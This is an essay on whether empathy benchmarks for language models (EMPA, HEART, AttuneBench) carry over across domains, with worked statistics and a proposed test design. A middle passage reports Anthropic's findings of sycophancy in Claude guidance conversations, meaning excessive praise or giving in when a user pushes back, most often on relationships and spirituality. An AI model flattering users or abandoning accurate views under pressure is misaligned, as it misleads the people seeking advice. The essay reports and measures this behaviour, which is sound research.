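*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. Nearly 80% concerned practical guidance, information or writing. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, but most of this personal use isn't about feelings. Only 1.9% of messages in the study concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

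Other estimates of emotional use are higher because they count different things.

| What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude conversations asking what to do in one's personal life | About 6% |
| ChatGPT use for "expressing", which is neither asking for something nor getting a task done | 11% |
| Turns in SENSE-7 where users thought empathy applied | 45.9% |

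OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of use as asking and 40% as doing. Its "expressing" category includes play and exploration, so it is a poor measure of emotional need. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled conversations from about 639,000 users in March and April 2026. A classifier found 37,657 conversations that asked for guidance, such as whether to take a job.

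None of these figures measures the share of conversations in which empathy would help. If a man who has just lost his job asks for a cover letter, a classifier that sorts by topic would probably file the conversation under writing, so the 1.9% is likely too low. The SENSE-7 figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the study drew participants' attention to empathy. The true share could lie almost anywhere between the two.

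Most empathy tests still have a very different mix from any of these estimates, since nearly every item in EPITOME, HEART and EMPA involves someone with a personal difficulty. The medical studies fit actual use better in one respect, because health and wellness was the largest category of personal guidance in Anthropic's data, at 27%. Few empathy tests focus on careers, which came next at 26%, ahead of relationships at 12% and personal finance at 11%.

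### Do scores carry over to other topics?

Comparisons between domains are cleanest within a single benchmark, because the scoring method stays the same. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues divided EMPA's 30 scenarios equally among leisure, health, daily life, values and beliefs, relationships, and careers. Models' results on relationships followed the overall ranking most closely. The gap between the strongest models and the rest was widest on values and beliefs.

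The top nine models' scores were closer together on physical and mental health than in any other area, so a health-only test would have been the least useful for choosing among them. One weaker model, Doubao 1.5 Character, scored near zero on values and relationships. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues suggest that its training favoured entertainment and light social conversation.

These patterns are tentative because each area has only five scenarios. EMPA also varies the topic but not the task. The model always has to support a simulated person in a crisis, whether that person is worried about a career or a belief.

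AttuneBench has the same limitation, although its topics are more varied. Lubrano and colleagues took its 50 topics from research on everyday talk and on the conversations people try to avoid. Models did worst on romantic relationships, but topic category explained at most 2.2% of the variation in any of the main scores. This is some evidence against the charge that the results are narrow, because a model that understands people talking about money may do about as well when they talk about hobbies. It doesn't show that the same model will respond well to someone who wants a document edited.

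The models' scores varied more with how the participant's mood changed than with the topic. In 40 of the 200 conversations, the participant's mood became more negative. The models were worst at estimating emotions in these conversations, averaging 0.195, compared with 0.287 when mood improved. But these were also the conversations where they best predicted which reply the person would prefer, choosing correctly 55.8% of the time. A test made up only of such conversations would therefore underestimate how well the models estimate emotions and overestimate how well they predict preferences.

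Rankings can also reverse depending on which skill is tested. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 11 models at predicting which reply a participant preferred, but the worst at answering yes-or-no questions about behaviour from the participant's point of view, where Mistral Large was the best. The AttuneBench website therefore recommends looking at all of a model's scores instead of relying on the combined score.

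Evidence from real conversations also suggests that a model's faults vary with the subject. Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for sycophancy, such as excessive praise or giving in when a user pushes back. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test of career advice alone could easily have missed the problem.

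Improvements may carry over better to other domains. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations about relationships, and tested it by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and less often on other subjects too. However, the two versions differed in many ways, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training. Anthropic also used one of its own models to grade the responses.

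### The same models on two benchmarks

Two benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank models in a similar order. Four models appear under the same names in both *HEART* and EMPA. The numbers in brackets give each model's rank among these four.

| Model | HEART rating | EMPA score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1,553 (1) | 86.2 (3) |
| GPT-4o | 1,496 (2) | 33.7 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,478 (3) | 90.7 (2) |
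| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,471 (4) | 99.8 (1) |

The order is almost reversed. For $n$ models without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The differences here are 2, 2, 1 and 3, so the squares add up to 18 and the correlation is −0.8.

Four models are too few to conclude much from that result. They can be ranked in 24 different orders, and eight of those have a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, with any given ranking. Two unrelated rankings would therefore correlate this strongly by chance one time in three.

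A shared model name is weak evidence that two research teams tested the same system, because the two versions of GPT-4o in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* had very different scores. Models in the middle of the HEART ranking also have similar scores. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are 25 points apart, which corresponds to the higher-ranked model winning about 54% of comparisons.

If the reversal is real, the difference in format could explain it. HEART scores one short reply, while EMPA scores a whole conversation. A model could be good at writing single replies but poor at sustaining a conversation, even on the same topic.

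Comparisons with AttuneBench are weaker still, because it shares only one model with each of the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest combined score in AttuneBench and came first in EMPA. This is encouraging, but one model isn't enough to show that the two rankings are related.

Even if model rankings clearly agreed across domains, the agreement might reflect general ability, since a more capable model tends to do better at most things. Paech (2023) found that scores on the original EQ-Bench (60 questions in English) correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In *HEART*, ratings correlated at 0.70 with an index of general ability across 15 models, so the index can account for about half of the variation in those ratings ($0.70^2 = 0.49$).

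Two empathy benchmarks might therefore agree mainly because both reward general ability. A better test would compare models that are similar in general ability but differ in empathy. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both scored 65 on the general index, but o3 scored 117 points higher on HEART. If o3 also handled upset customers or anxious job applicants better, that would be evidence that something more specific than general ability carries over to other domains.

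### How the mix of conversations changes the winner

Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 with people in distress and 40 on everyday tasks, where users also judge whether the amount of empathy was right. Model B scores 75 and 70. A test that covers only distress would rank A first, which could mislead someone choosing an assistant for everyday tasks.

Now suppose that 10% of an assistant's conversations involve distress and 90% are everyday tasks. The averages are

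$$A = 0.1 \times 90 + 0.9 \times 40 = 45$$

$$B = 0.1 \times 75 + 0.9 \times 70 = 70.5$$

Model B is far ahead. Model A is the better choice only for a service where more than two-thirds of conversations involve distress, such as a support line.

This calculation gives every conversation equal weight, although a cold reply to someone in despair could do far more harm than unwanted sympathy in a reply about a recipe. With the same mix of conversations, A would score higher than B overall if a point on distress counted more than 18 times as much as a point on everyday tasks. Some people would consider that weight reasonable for conversations about suicide but far too high for those about a bad day at work. Choosing the better model therefore requires a judgement about harm as well as usage data.

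### The case for narrow tests

Conversations about distress may be a small share of use, but there are many of them. If people send ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million. A benchmark that sampled conversations in proportion to use would contain very few of them, and even fewer that involve real danger.

Narrow tests can also apply clearer standards. Clinicians can say what a reply to someone planning self-harm ought to include, and a doctor can check a reply about a catheter against the patient's record. No comparable standard exists for how warm an email about a late invoice should be. Experts and LLM judges can agree closely on specific features of supportive replies, but it is unclear whether they would agree as closely on replies to requests for practical help.

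A broad test can't replace evaluation in each domain. Lubrano and colleagues warn that a high AttuneBench score means a model accurately predicted people's preferences in 200 conversations and does not show that the model is safe for clinical use. They recommend a separate safety review for each domain.

A narrow test is a problem only when the conclusion goes beyond what was tested. A study of replies to prostate cancer patients can support a claim about such replies without testing other domains. The criticism by Shayegani and colleagues is strongest against general claims based on a single kind of conversation, such as the claim that one model is "more empathetic" than another.

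### Designing a broader test

A test for general assistants could start from records of what people ask, with their consent and without identifying details. Sampling purely by frequency would be a mistake, though. Out of 1,000 ChatGPT messages, only about 19 would concern relationships and personal reflection. If scores typically varied by 20 points around their average, the standard error for 19 conversations would be about 4.6 points, too large to separate most leading models. With 200 conversations it would be 1.4. Researchers should therefore collect enough conversations of each kind, including rare and dangerous ones, and adjust for frequency afterwards:

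$$S_m = \sum_k w_k s_{mk}$$

Here $s_{mk}$ is model $m$'s score in domain $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Publishing the separate domain scores would let a hospital and a software company each apply weights that suit their own users. It would also reveal when a model did well on average but badly in one domain.

The domains should differ in task as well as topic. Editing a complaint to a landlord, explaining a tax rule and talking through a family quarrel require different things from a model, and the user might be upset in any of them. Including both calm and upset users for each task would show whether a model can tell them apart.

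The target level of empathy also has to vary, and users should set it by saying how much they want before the conversation and then judging the amount in each reply. Their average answer for each kind of task would be a sensible default, and the individual answers would show how often that default is wrong.

The people who made the requests should rate the replies, with experts separately checking accuracy and safety. This takes a lot of work. Lubrano and colleagues found turn-by-turn annotation laborious, and their participants often preferred shorter conversations. Rating only some of the turns would reduce the work. It would also help to have the same people contribute conversations in several domains, so that a difference between domains isn't just a difference between groups of users. Native speakers would need to do the same in each language the test covers.

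Finally, researchers should measure how much the ranking changes between domains. One way is to split each score into four parts:

$$s_{mk} = \mu + a_m + b_k + c_{mk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better or worse the model is in general, and $b_k$ is how easy the domain is. The last term, $c_{mk}$, is how much better or worse the model does in that domain than the other three terms would predict. If $c_{mk}$ is always close to zero, the models keep the same order in every domain, and a test in one domain is enough to rank them.

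In the invented example, the four scores average 68.75, and Model A's own average is 3.75 points lower. Given A's general level and how easy each domain is, A scores 11.25 points higher than expected on distress and 11.25 points lower than expected on everyday tasks. These differences are three times as large as A's general deficit, which is why the ranking reverses. With real data, researchers would have to repeat each test several times to separate such differences from random variation.

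Testing more models could show which domains predict one another. With 16 models, a rank correlation of about 0.5 or more between two domains would be unlikely to arise by chance. If scores on career advice closely followed scores on family quarrels, later tests could drop one of them and spend the money on a domain where models rank differently.
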